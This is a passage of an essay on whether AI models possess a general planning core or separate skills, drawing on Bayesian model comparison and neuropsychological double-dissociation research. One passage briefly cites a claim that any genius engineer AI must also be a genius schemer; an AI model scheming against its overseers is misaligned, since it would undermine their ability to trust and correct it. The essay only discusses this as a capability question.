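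The boundary between the core and the auxiliary factors is also unclear. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces uneven performance to specific missing abilities, including metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own work. If metacognition is an auxiliary factor, a model without it might have an intact core behind a bottleneck. But steering includes overcoming obstacles, which seems to require noticing that something has gone wrong. On this view, the same model lacks part of the core. Anyone who claims that a core is present but hidden should specify beforehand which abilities belong to it, because otherwise they could explain away any failure by excluding the missing ability from the core.

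### The argument for a core

The argument for a core has five premises:

1. The system succeeds at hard, unfamiliar tasks in some domains.
2. Those tasks require steering, and stored answers would not be enough.
3. Tasks in its weak domains need the same kind of steering, such as setting subgoals and changing a plan that isn't working.
4. Training tends to produce one piece of machinery for one kind of work, even when the work comes up in many domains.
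5. In the weak domains, poor perception, missing knowledge or some other bottleneck is enough to explain the failures.

The conclusion is that the system probably has a general steering core, which bottlenecks hide in its weak domains.

Premise 1 is well supported. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they looked for increasingly demanding evidence, from adequate conversation up to olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and judged that leading models had supplied it. Astra's spanning-tree algorithm has since strengthened the case. But the paper's conclusion is about what a system can do, so it would hold even if many unrelated mechanisms produced the system's abilities.

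Premise 2 is plausible for new discoveries, though a deep search through shallow patterns might also produce some of them. Premise 3 is only that the work is similar, which gives a functional core. The argument needs premise 4 to get from similar work to shared machinery, and premise 4 has the weakest support. It also matters in practice. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* claims that any genius engineer must also be a genius schemer. If premise 4 is false, an AI might be brilliant at engineering but hopeless at scheming.

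Premise 5 is the easiest to test, and people who believe in a core tend to accept it too readily. Even if it is true, it only answers an objection. Without premise 4, the rest of the argument also fits a system with several separate skills, some of which are hidden.

### The argument for separate skills

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. The system does well at one task and badly at another that seems to need the same steering.
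2. If one core served both tasks, the system would do about equally well at both unless some auxiliary factor made a difference.
3. No auxiliary factor explains the gap.
4. The system succeeds where its training coverage was greatest.

The conclusion is that it probably learned a separate skill for each kind of task.

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives a good example of premise 1. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse, although the arithmetic was the same. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

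Premise 3 is hard to establish, even here. Ignoring an irrelevant number is an extra demand, and a model that has seen thousands of textbook problems may have learned that every number in them matters. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Sutskever's remark is about learning in general, and models might generalise poorly in what they know and perceive while using the same planner throughout.

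Premise 4 gives less support than it seems to. A core limited by missing knowledge would also perform best where training coverage was greatest, because training supplies the knowledge.

History also supports the view that the skills are separate, as Ngo argued from chess, Go and protein folding. A reply posted under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes the same point about mathematics, planning and language, which it calls decomposable like any other technology. K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute extends this idea to general intelligence, which it models as a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. This is a good reason not to infer a core from breadth alone, but it doesn't show that any particular system is built from separate skills, because a single core could produce the same breadth.

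Both arguments may be partly right. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* borrows psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which consists of learned knowledge and patterns, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle new problems. It argues that training gives language models a great deal of crystallised intelligence and much less fluid intelligence, though the two lie on a continuum. Its author once thought that human-level performance on the SAT, an American university entrance test, would mean general intelligence, but models now do very well on it and are still mediocre at many other tasks. A model like this could have a weak core that guides some of its behaviour and a large stock of learned patterns that guides the rest.

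### When a bottleneck counts as evidence

Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, and Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the explanations. For hypotheses A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The first ratio on the right is how much more plausible A was to begin with. The other compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the data.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, shows why flexibility is a disadvantage. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits the rule "add 4", but it also fits a complicated cubic formula. Suppose the starting number and the number to add could each have been any whole number from −50 to 50. The chance that a rule of the form "add n" would produce this sequence is 1/101 × 1/101, or about one in ten thousand. A cubic formula has far more possible settings, nearly all of which produce other sequences,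 so the chance that it would produce this one is only about 2.5 in a trillion. If the two kinds of rule were equally plausible beforehand, the odds are forty million to one in favour of the "add n" rule.

A core with freely adjustable bottlenecks is like the cubic formula. Suppose the core is 0.9 and someone chooses the bottleneck after seeing the score. The bottleneck can be anything from 0 to 1, so the hypothesis allows any score from 0 to 90%. If the probability is spread evenly, each percentage point gets 1/90. The rival hypothesis, a separate skill of unknown strength, allows any score from 0 to 100%, so each point gets 1/100. A score of 20% therefore favours the core by a ratio of only 1.1. If the core's strength is also adjustable, the core hypothesis can cover the whole range, and this advantage disappears.

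Blaming a bottleneck can still be reasonable. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, recalls that when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams saved Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong about that orbit, and Einstein's later explained it. Both proposals were sensible, and nobody could have told which was right just from the fact that it fitted the orbit.

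Gershman also gives a formula for dividing the blame. Let h be the hypothesis that the system has a core, and a the assumption that no bottleneck got in its way. If failure is impossible when both are true and certain otherwise, then after a failure

P(h | failure) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that there is a core. If they were 90% sure that nothing would get in its way, a failure should reduce their confidence to 9%. If they were only 20% sure, their confidence should fall only to 44%. Astra's failure with the laundry is therefore weak evidence against a core, since everyone knew that robot hands were clumsy. Its reported trouble working out what users want is stronger evidence against one, because that task needs no hands or cameras.

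Researchers can find real support for a core hypothesis if they measure the bottlenecks first. Suppose they test a robot's perception and its knowledge of a building in ways that involve no planning, and calculate that the robot should succeed at 15 to 25% of navigation tasks if it has the core. If all scores in that range are equally likely, each percentage point has a probability of 1/10, compared with 1/100 under a rival hypothesis in which all scores from 0 to 100% are equally likely. A score of 20% is therefore ten times as likely under the core hypothesis, and someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should become 91% confident in the core. A score of 60% would refute the core hypothesis, because its probability under that hypothesis was zero.

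Nobody should be so certain of the range. If the researchers leave a 5% chance that the score falls outside it, a score of 20% favours the core by 9.5 to 1, and a score of 60% favours the rival by 18 to 1. The high score would also be evidence against all the assumptions taken together, so there might still be a core, and the mistake might be in the measurement of perception or in the rule for combining the factors.

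A model's abilities and a task's demands can be measured before the model attempts the task. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe, a method that rates tasks by their demands on 18 dimensions and uses a model's ability profile to predict its success on new tasks. The study also found that contradictory claims about whether AI can reason came from tests that demanded different levels of the same abilities. Accurate predictions show that the profile is useful, but each ability in it may still summarise several mechanisms.

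The tenfold figure also depends on comparing the core with a hypothesis that barely constrains the score. A better alternative is that navigation is a separate skill limited by the same bottlenecks, knowledge and perception. In the example at the start, these allow at most 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% success. If the separate skill is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 1, each percentage point from 0 to 22.5% has a probability of 1/22.5. A score of 20% then favours the core by only 2.25 to 1. Most of the tenfold support was for the bottlenecks, which both hypotheses now include.

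Similar results in more domains would strengthen the case for a core. Five successful predictions, each favouring a core by 2.25 to 1, would together favour it by about 58 to 1 if the strengths of separate skills were independent of one another. Anyone arguing for separate skills would have to explain why five unrelated skills all came out at about 0.9 after correcting for the bottlenecks. MacKay describes a similar coincidence in the old Earth-centred astronomy, where two of the numbers for every planet happened to match the period and radius of the sun's supposed path round the Earth, a coincidence that Copernicus's theory did not need. Unlike the planets' numbers, though, the strengths of separate skills could match because one developer trained all five to the same standard.

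## Dissociations and the patterns that rule out a single quantity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before AI. A stroke or head injury also leaves a person with an uneven profile. The damage may have weakened one capacity that many tasks need, or destroyed one of several separate parts. Psychologists learned more by comparing people with different profiles than by studying one profile at a time. Evaluators can compare AI models in much the same way.

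### Associations and dissociations

An association is a pattern in which two abilities fail together, as when a stroke patient can no longer read or name objects. This pattern doesn't show that reading and naming depend on one component, because the stroke may have destroyed two separate components that lie next to each other in the brain.

A single dissociation, in which one ability fails and another survives, may mean that the two abilities depend on separate components, or just that the failed task is harder. Tim Shallice, a British neuropsychologist, gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate reading system for rare words. By 1930, Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats. Rats missing up to half of their cortex could still run a simple maze, but those missing more than 15% had serious trouble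 with a complex one, whichever part was missing.

Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, can make it hard to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. The temporal lobes may specialise in vision, or they may serve both senses, with vision more easily disturbed. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a way to test the second explanation, as the philosopher Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Teuber argued that researchers should look for damage elsewhere that impairs touch but spares vision. If they find it, the greater fragility of vision alone cannot explain both results. He called this combination of results a double dissociation.

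Teuber said that researchers need a double dissociation for "conclusive proof" of specialised functions. This was too strong, because other explanations of the same data are always possible. Psychologists later dropped his condition that the two injuries be in different places, because they were more interested in the components of the mind than in their location in the brain. A double dissociation now requires only two individuals with opposite dissociations on the same two tasks.

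### HM and KF

The best-known double dissociation involves two patients with damaged memories. In September 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, known as HM, to treat his severe epilepsy. Scoville and Milner describe the result in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). When Milner examined HM in April 1955, he thought it was March 1953. He had just been talking to another doctor, but denied that anyone had spoken to him. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. But on a test of learning word pairs, he scored zero on the hard pairs and did not improve with practice. He could still repeat six digits forward and five backward.

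KF had the opposite problem from HM. A motorcycle accident had injured the left side of his brain eleven years before Warrington and Shallice (1969) reported his case in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*. When they read digits to him, he correctly repeated all the single digits but only 12 of 20 pairs, 6 of 20 strings of three, and 1 of 20 strings of four. But he learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, compared with an average of nine for uninjured people, and remembered seven of the words two months later. On the same test of word pairs that HM failed, KF scored 14.5, close to the average of 15.7 for his age group.

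Warrington and Shallice tested separately whether problems with hearing or speaking explained his poor repetition, and found that neither did. To test his hearing, they read out lists of numbers at one per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He caught all 20 targets and tapped wrongly once. To test his speech, they let him point to digits on a card instead of saying them, but he did no better overall.

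They also found that KF's problem was narrower than a general loss of short-term memory. He had mainly lost the ability to hold on to words and numbers that he heard. When he saw the digits in print, he repeated 19 of 20 pairs correctly.

Most psychologists of the 1960s thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted this model, because his injury could have spared the short-term store and destroyed something that only long-term memory needs. Under the same model, KF should have had great trouble learning anything because he had so little short-term memory, but he did not. Shallice told Warrington the case was "theoretically impossible" when she first described it to him. KF's case led psychologists to favour models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for heard words.

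KF alone was enough to undermine the old model. If one ability requires another, nobody should have the first without the second, so a single dissociation in that direction is strong evidence against the requirement. Another patient, GR, undermined psychologists' belief that readers had to convert print into sound before they could understand it. GR read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman", so he understood some of the meaning without the sound. By the same reasoning, Astra alone would refute a theory that a mind must master household chores before it can do research mathematics.

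If psychologists had known only KF, they could have explained his results by saying that repeating digits is harder than learning word pairs, and that a general weakness of memory affects the harder task first. HM's results contradict that explanation, because he repeated digits easily but could not learn the hard word pairs.

### What the inference assumes

Drawing conclusions about how memory normally works from these two injured people requires several assumptions. One is that the mind has components that can fail at least partly independently. The psychologist Max Coltheart pointed out that these components must also be at least partly separate in the brain. If every component were spread across the whole brain, almost any injury would damage all of them, and researchers would see no dissociations however many components there were.

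Another assumption, in Coltheart's version, is that an injury can impair or delete components and connections but cannot create new ones. Alfonso Caramazza called a similar assumption transparency, meaning that the undamaged components work much as they did before. If KF's brain had grown a new route into long-term memory during the eleven years after his accident, his ability to learn words would not be evidence that other people have such a route. The assumption still allows patients to work around an injury using components they already had.

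The inference also assumes that everyone's mind has the same architecture before injury, though people can differ in how well each component works. Without this assumption, HM and KF might always have had different kinds of memory system, and researchers could not combine their cases into an account of a single system.

These assumptions are less secure when the differences arise during development, as McClelland and Lupyan (2003) argue in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. The same concern applies to AI models, which differ mainly because developers trained them differently. But comparisons between models don't always have to assume damage. The arguments below concern whether the models could differ only in the amount of one thing. They still assume that a given amount of it would produce the same score in any of the models, which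 is a form of the common-architecture assumption.

### Deciding whether a dissociation is real

Researchers traditionally counted a patient as having a dissociation if one score was below the normal range and the other was inside it. Under this rule, two almost equal scores can count as a dissociation. If the normal range ends two standard deviations below the average of a control group, a patient with scores of −2.1 and −1.9 is classified as having one impaired ability and one normal ability.

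Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, added a requirement. The patient must still have a deficit on task X and a normal score on task Y, but the gap between the two scores must also be unusual compared with the gaps found in the control group. A simple version of the test is

t = (z_X − z_Y) / √[(2 − 2r) × (n + 1)/n]

Here z_X and z_Y are the patient's scores in standard deviations from the control average, r is the correlation between the tasks in the control group, and n is the number of controls. Researchers compare t with a t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating what is normal from a small control group. With 20 controls, t has to be above about 2.09 or below about −2.09 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

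If r is 0.6, the patient with scores of −2.1 and −1.9 has a t of −0.22, so there is no dissociation. A patient with scores of −3.5 and −0.5 has a t of −3.27, which is significant.

The added requirement prevents many false dissociations. Suppose a patient's true ability on both tasks is exactly at the edge of the normal range. If chance errors push each score up or down independently, one score will fall inside the range and the other outside it half the time. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* confirmed through simulations that patients who are equally impaired on both tasks very often meet the traditional criteria for a dissociation. The error rate was acceptable when the added requirement was included.

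A gap of a given size is more unusual when the two tasks are more strongly correlated. With the formula, a gap of one standard deviation gives an unremarkable t of 0.69 if the tasks are uncorrelated, but a t of 2.18 if the correlation is 0.9, because people's scores on the two tasks then rarely differ that much. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) compared ways of defining dissociations in two large groups of patients. It found that researchers who ignored the correlation could miss many cases, especially when the two tests were closely related.

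The natural control group for an AI model is other models, but there are seldom many comparable ones. The tests are often small too. In Robots' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the 16 jobs with grippers and Astra finished one. If the two models were equally good and their six successes fell at random among the 32 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence for separate skills.

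### Opposite profiles from one resource

Even a perfectly measured difference can mislead. Shallice showed in 1988 that a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation, if its tasks respond differently to the loss of the same resource. The resource might be attention, working memory or anything else that both tasks use. For example:

| | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
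| Patient A | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Patient B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

On task II, the score falls in proportion to the resource. On task I, a patient who has lost 30% of the resource still does very well, but performance collapses when most of it has gone. Patient A is therefore 25 points better at task I than at task II, and Patient B is 15 points better at task II than at task I. Both patients have damage to the same component, and B's is worse, although it would be natural to infer from these scores that each has damage to a different one. Shallice called this a resource artefact.

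The curves in this example are quite realistic. Bates and colleagues describe well-practised tasks on which people perform near their best until they have lost a lot of capacity, and then get worse quickly. They also give their own example, in which one patient has 75% of a capacity left and another 30%, and each does relatively better on a different task. The patients appear to have opposite problems but differ only in how much capacity they have lost.

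The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose a large model and a small one differ only in the strength of a shared planner, with coding as task I and robotics as task II. The large model would look like a coding specialist and the small one like a robotics specialist. But the large model would still be the better robot controller, scoring 70% at robotics against the small model's 20%.

This suggests a better comparison. Instead of asking which task each patient does best, researchers can ask which patient is better at each task. In the table, A is better than B at both. A crossover between patients is a pattern in which A does better than B on task I, and B does better than A on task II. If a larger amount of the resource never lowers either score, one resource cannot produce a crossover:

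1. A scores higher than B on task I, so A must have more of the resource.
2. More of the resource never lowers the score on task II.
3. So A must do at least as well as B on task II.

A crossover contradicts the last step, and the argument holds for any two curves that never fall. Davies emphasises that the crossover matters more than whether each patient's better score is in the normal range. Two patients can each have one normal and one impaired score while all four scores lie so close to the edge of the normal range that the differences between the patients could be due to chance.

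The results from HM and KF pass this test. HM could repeat six digits, while KF could reliably repeat only one. But KF eventually learned all ten word pairs, including the four hard ones, and HM never learned a hard pair. No single quantity of "memory" that helps with both tasks can explain this.

A crossover between two patients can be informative even when one of them is impaired on both tasks. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) compared nine patients who had trouble repeating sequences with one, HS, who had trouble understanding and finding words. KK, one of the nine, repeated 18 of 60 digit strings correctly and named 19 of 20 pictures. HS repeated 39 strings and named 10 pictures. Healthy people averaged 55 strings, so HS was impaired at repetition as well as naming. But HS was significantly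 better than KK with digits and significantly worse with pictures, so a single quantity that helps with both tasks cannot explain the difference between the two patients.

Nearly sixty years after KF, psychologists can agree that such cases involve more than one quantity, but they still disagree about whether there are two systems. Some think that short-term memory has its own store, and others think that it consists of temporarily active parts of long-term memory. Bormann and colleagues took their results as evidence for a separate store. Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer replied that there was still no evidence that verbal short-term memory is independent of long-term knowledge of words. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, defended the study, pointing out that nobody had claimed the patients managed without such knowledge. He also wondered whether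 the disagreement was partly about labels, since repeating a list is both a memory task and a language task. Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, defended the original conclusion.

### Reversed association

The argument from a crossover assumes that the quantity helps with both tasks. This is reasonable for memory or attention, but some quantities help with one task and harm another. Suppose a developer divides a fixed training budget between coding and robotics. A model trained with 20% of the budget on robotics scores 80 at coding and 20 at robotics. Another, trained with 60% on robotics, scores 50 at coding and 55 at robotics. This is a crossover, but the models differ in a single quantity, the share of the budget spent on robotics.

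Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, looked for a pattern that would rule out this kind of explanation too. They called it a reversed association, meaning any relation between scores on two tasks that is not monotonic. A relation is monotonic if, as one score rises, the other either never falls or never rises. A reversed association needs at least three cases, because any two points fit a monotonic relation.

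Here is an example with three imaginary AI models:

| Model | Coding | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 20 |

Both scores rise from A to B, but from B to C coding rises and robotics falls. Suppose one quantity explains all three models, and more of it always means better coding. Then A has the least of it and C the most, so as the quantity increases, the robotics score goes from 20 to 60 and then down to 30. If more of the quantity always means worse coding, the order reverses, and robotics goes from 30 to 60 and then down to 20. Either way, the quantity isn't monotonically related to both scores. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, stresses that this holds even if the curve relating the quantity to each score is unknown. Researchers don't need to know how much a ten-point improvement in coding is worth, or whether the tests are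 equally hard.

The division of the training budget could therefore explain the difference between B and C, but not why B is better than A at both tasks. A difference in general ability could explain that advantage, but not how B differs from C. Two things must vary, such as the size of the budget and how the developer divides it.

Two doubts remain, and the first is about measurement. Suppose that C's true scores are 69 in coding and 31 in robotics, instead of 80 and 20. In the order A, C, B, the coding scores are then 40, 69 and 70 and the robotics scores are 30, 31 and 60. Both sets rise throughout, so a single quantity fits. C's 40-point deficit to B in robotics made the pattern look strong, but the pattern rules out a single quantity only if C is better than B at coding or worse than A at robotics, and each of those gaps is only ten points. With 100 attempts on each test, two equally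 good models would differ by that much roughly one time in ten. Both gaps would have to be wrong for a single quantity to fit, which is less likely, but evaluators should still repeat the tests before they rely on the pattern.

The other doubt is whether each score is monotonic. Suppose the three models are one model with different limits on thinking time. Longer thinking might keep improving its code. In robotics, some thinking would help, but too much would leave the robot standing still while a bottle fell. Differences in thinking time alone could then produce the scores in the table. A reversed association rules out a single quantity only if evaluators have good reason to think that each score is monotonic in that quantity.

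### A shared core that produces the pattern

Suppose the measurements are sound and the assumption holds. The three models must then differ in more than one quantity, which may seem to refute a general steering core. It does not, because a core is rarely the only thing that varies. Suppose that coding depends only on the core and that robotics depends on the core multiplied by perception:

| Model | Core | Perception | Coding (core) | Robotics (core × perception) |
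|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

This reproduces all six scores. The same core guides performance in both domains. A stronger core always improves performance in both, and better perception never reduces it. C has the strongest core of the three but very poor perception.

The models might instead have unrelated coding and robotics skills, with strengths equal to their scores, and this explanation fits equally well. A reversed association excludes only the simplest version of the core hypothesis, in which the strength of the core is the only relevant difference between models. Hardly anyone who believes in a core would defend that version, since they already attribute the weak domains to bottlenecks.

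The explanation in the table can be tested in two ways. It requires C's perception to be much worse than B's, which evaluators could check with a test that involves no planning. It also implies that no model can score higher at robotics than at coding, because perception cannot be greater than 1. A model that scored 50 at coding and 90 at robotics would refute it. Defenders of a core could then plausibly add another factor that limits coding but not robotics, such as knowledge of programming languages, but they would need to measure that factor too.

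In *Beyond Existence* (2003), Kadlec and van Rooij listed seven ways in which one or two mental processes could underlie two tasks, and checked which could produce a reversed association under increasingly strict assumptions. One of the seven has a process that serves both tasks and another that serves only one, just as the core serves coding and robotics while perception serves only robotics. If the two processes can vary independently, this arrangement can produce a reversed association even under the strictest assumptions they considered, and so can two completely separate processes. Stricter assumptions about the curves therefore don't help distinguish a shared core with a bottleneck from two separate skills.

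Kadlec and van Rooij also corrected a claim by Dunn and Kirsner, who had thought that a reversed association could arise only from processes that vary independently. Their counterexample has two processes, with strengths p₁ and p₂, that are rigidly linked:

p₂ = −p₁²

Performance on one task is p₁ + p₂, which equals p₁ − p₁². This sum rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on another task depends only on p₁ and always rises with it, the two tasks together show a reversed association.

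In an AI model, p₁ could be planning ability, which improves with model size, and p₂ could be speed, which gets worse. Coding needs only planning, while robotics needs both. Suppose three models that differ only in size have planning strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their coding scores, on an arbitrary scale, are also 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and their robotics scores are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.09. The middle model is better than the smallest at both tasks, and the biggest is the best at coding but the worst at robotics. Size has a non-monotonic effect on robotics because it improves planning but reduces speed, even though better planning and greater speed each always help.

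To infer that two processes vary independently, researchers would have to assume that both tasks improve with each process and that the processes, if linked, rise and fall together. Kadlec and van Rooij note that under these assumptions an ordinary crossover already rules out a single process. The reversed association is most useful when researchers are unsure whether the same quantity might help with one task and harm the other.

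Researchers now usually look for a reversed association by plotting scores on one task against scores on the other, a method called state-trace analysis. If the points don't lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls, more than one quantity must be varying. Ashby (2019) argues that these plots provide no information about the number of underlying systems. Two quantities can vary even when a single planner does all the steering, as in the example of the core and perception. Points on a single rising curve also don't prove that there is a core, because a developer that spends more on everything can improve two separate planners together.

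## Why double dissociations do not prove separate systems

When two patients or two AI models show a genuine crossover, no single quantity that helps with both tasks can explain the difference between them. But tasks that share nearly all their machinery can produce this pattern in several ways, so a crossover does not prove that a separate system performs each task.

### Small parts on a common system

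*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) uses food allergies to show that a double dissociation can occur without separate systems. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. This is a perfect double dissociation, and someone who knew no anatomy might infer that people have separate systems for digesting the two foods. We know this is false because the same organs digest both, and only some subtle chemical processes differ.

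Suppose two tasks share everything except one small component each. Damage to the shared part makes both tasks worse. Damage to either small component can make its task impossible and leave the other unaffected. The dissociation can be complete even when the component is tiny, because it depends on whether the task can be done without the component, not on how much of the processing the component does.

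Two AI models with identical planners could show a double dissociation. Suppose one has never learned a robot's command format, so it writes excellent software but can't move the robot at all. The other knows the format but keeps making syntax errors, so it controls the robot well but its programs don't run. We could correctly infer that each task needs something the other doesn't, but not that coding and robotics rely on separate systems. The parts specific to each task might be a tiny fraction of the machinery, and a general steering core could be most of the rest.

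### Unequal reliance on the same parts

The special components need not belong to only one task. In another of Chater's examples, one athlete gets blisters from throwing the javelin too much and another gets them from putting the shot. Each can still do the other's event, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. Yet both events use the whole hand, the same arm and most of the body.

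In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut found something similar in an artificial neural network he had built with Shallice to read words. The network turns a word's spelling into a rough guess at its meaning. A group of "clean-up" units then exchanges signals with the units that represent meaning until the guess becomes exact. Every word goes through both stages, but the clean-up stage matters more for concrete words, such as "rope", than for abstract words, such as "role". Concrete words have more features of meaning, which the clean-up units can use to correct the guess.

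Plaut damaged the two stages separately. When he removed 20% of the connections leading from the spelling units, the network lost far more abstract words than concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections to the clean-up units, it lost more concrete words than abstract ones. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes two patients who show the same two patterns. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut's network produced both patterns without a separate system for each kind of word, so the patients' scores do not prove that the brain has separate systems.

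Bullinaria thinks the dispute over this network is largely about terminology, since someone could reasonably call its two stages modules. On that reading, the double dissociation did reveal two distinct parts, but it was misleading about what they do, because neither part is specifically for concrete words or for abstract words. McClelland and Lupyan say that in such models generally, one system handles both categories, but each category depends more on a different part of it.

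Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, used a network with even less structure, in which spelling connects directly to meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed abstract words more. But at every level of damage, some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words, so damage to the same set of connections can produce opposite deficits. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they set no minimum size for the difference, and a patient like HM has a far more severe deficit. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only one kind of deficit, for concrete words.

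Suppose two AI models both propose a plan and then check it. Writing a mathematical proof depends heavily on checking, since one bad step ruins the proof. Planning a birthday party depends more on having good ideas, and small mistakes hardly matter. A model that proposes well but checks carelessly will be better at planning parties, and one that proposes poorly but checks strictly will be better at proofs, even though both use the same two-stage planner for everything.

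### Backup strategies

Two tasks can doubly dissociate even if they normally rely equally on all the same parts. Chater compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People usually do both standing up and with their right hand. Someone who injures that hand can no longer write properly but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation shows only which injuries people can work around in each task.

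AI models often have backup strategies too. Suppose one model is bad at arithmetic and another is bad at reading numbers in scanned documents, and both have to keep accounts and negotiate prices by telephone. The first can use a calculator for the accounts but has no time to use one during a call. The second can ask the other person on the call to repeat a price, but has no such backup when it misreads a scanned receipt. The first model will therefore seem specialized for bookkeeping and the second for negotiation, although both jobs need arithmetic and reading. Evaluators could test this explanation by taking the calculator away. If the explanation is right, the first model will become bad at both jobs.

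### Damage along a continuum

In some cases it makes little sense to ask how many systems there are. Davies quotes an example from Shallice in which two patients are blind in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the opposite problem. Different brain cells respond to the two positions, but the cells form a continuous map, with no boundary where a 9-degree system ends and a 15-degree system begins.

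How far ahead a model plans might be a continuum of this kind. One model might do well at tasks that take ten minutes and badly at tasks that take a month, because its developer trained it mostly on short tasks. Another might have the opposite profile. Even if somewhat different parts of the network handled different lengths of time, those parts might overlap gradually, and calling them a short-term planner and a long-term planner would be misleading.

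### A circuit with known wiring

Athletes and allergies are only analogies. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) uses an example whose whole mechanism researchers can inspect, a circuit that computers use to store a single bit. Each of its seven components performs a simple logical operation. The circuit receives a stream of a's and b's and can do two tasks. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps outputting one letter and ignores the rest of the stream.

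Chater and Ganis cut each wire in turn and damaged each component in various ways. Five of the lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both. Following the usual reasoning, they drew diagrams of systems that might produce these results. The most natural one had a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a third part that chose between them. Nothing in the real circuit corresponds to these modules.

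Different faults in the same circuit can impair either repetition or rehearsal and spare the other. One signal switches the stored letter from b back to a. Without it, a circuit that starts with an a gets stuck at the first b, so repetition fails. Rehearsal still works, because it only requires the circuit to take in one letter and hold it. Other wires form a loop that keeps the stored letter in place. If one of these breaks, repetition still works because letters can pass straight through, but rehearsal fails because the circuit can't hold a letter after the input is cut off.

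The most accurate simple description of the circuit is that one half lets letters in and the other half holds them. Both halves work in both tasks. Given this description, a reader would expect damage to either half to impair both tasks, so the double dissociation wrongly seems to rule it out.

But with only seven components, every wire matters a great deal. Bullinaria argues that the same problem affected early demonstrations with neural networks, in which single artificial neurons acted almost as modules. Bullinaria and Chater found in 1995 that such double dissociations disappeared as they made the networks larger, leaving only a single dissociation in which the network lost irregular items before regular ones. To avoid the artefact, a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units (those between its input and output).

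Bullinaria later found an exception. A larger network without modules could produce a crossover if the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often in training as the regular ones and the researcher compared two kinds of damage. This took careful balancing, although irregular words are more common in English. It is unclear how much the size of modern AI models guards against such crossovers. Losing a few connections at random would rarely change such a model much, but two models with different training can differ in all their connections.

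### Opposite cases by chance

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, proposed that some double dissociations need no special explanation. They trained a network to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, including regular forms such as "houses" and irregular ones such as "mice". Psychologists had cited double dissociations as evidence that people use separate mechanisms for regular and irregular forms, but this network used one set of hidden units for all the words.

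Juola and Plunkett then made 1,065 copies of the trained network and removed a different random 3% of the connections from each. They measured how much of the original performance each copy kept on each kind of word. The results formed a lopsided bell curve, with most copies having moderate problems and a few doing surprisingly well or badly. Performance on one kind of word only partly predicted performance on another. Some copies therefore did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the opposite, even though all had lost the same proportion of their connections.

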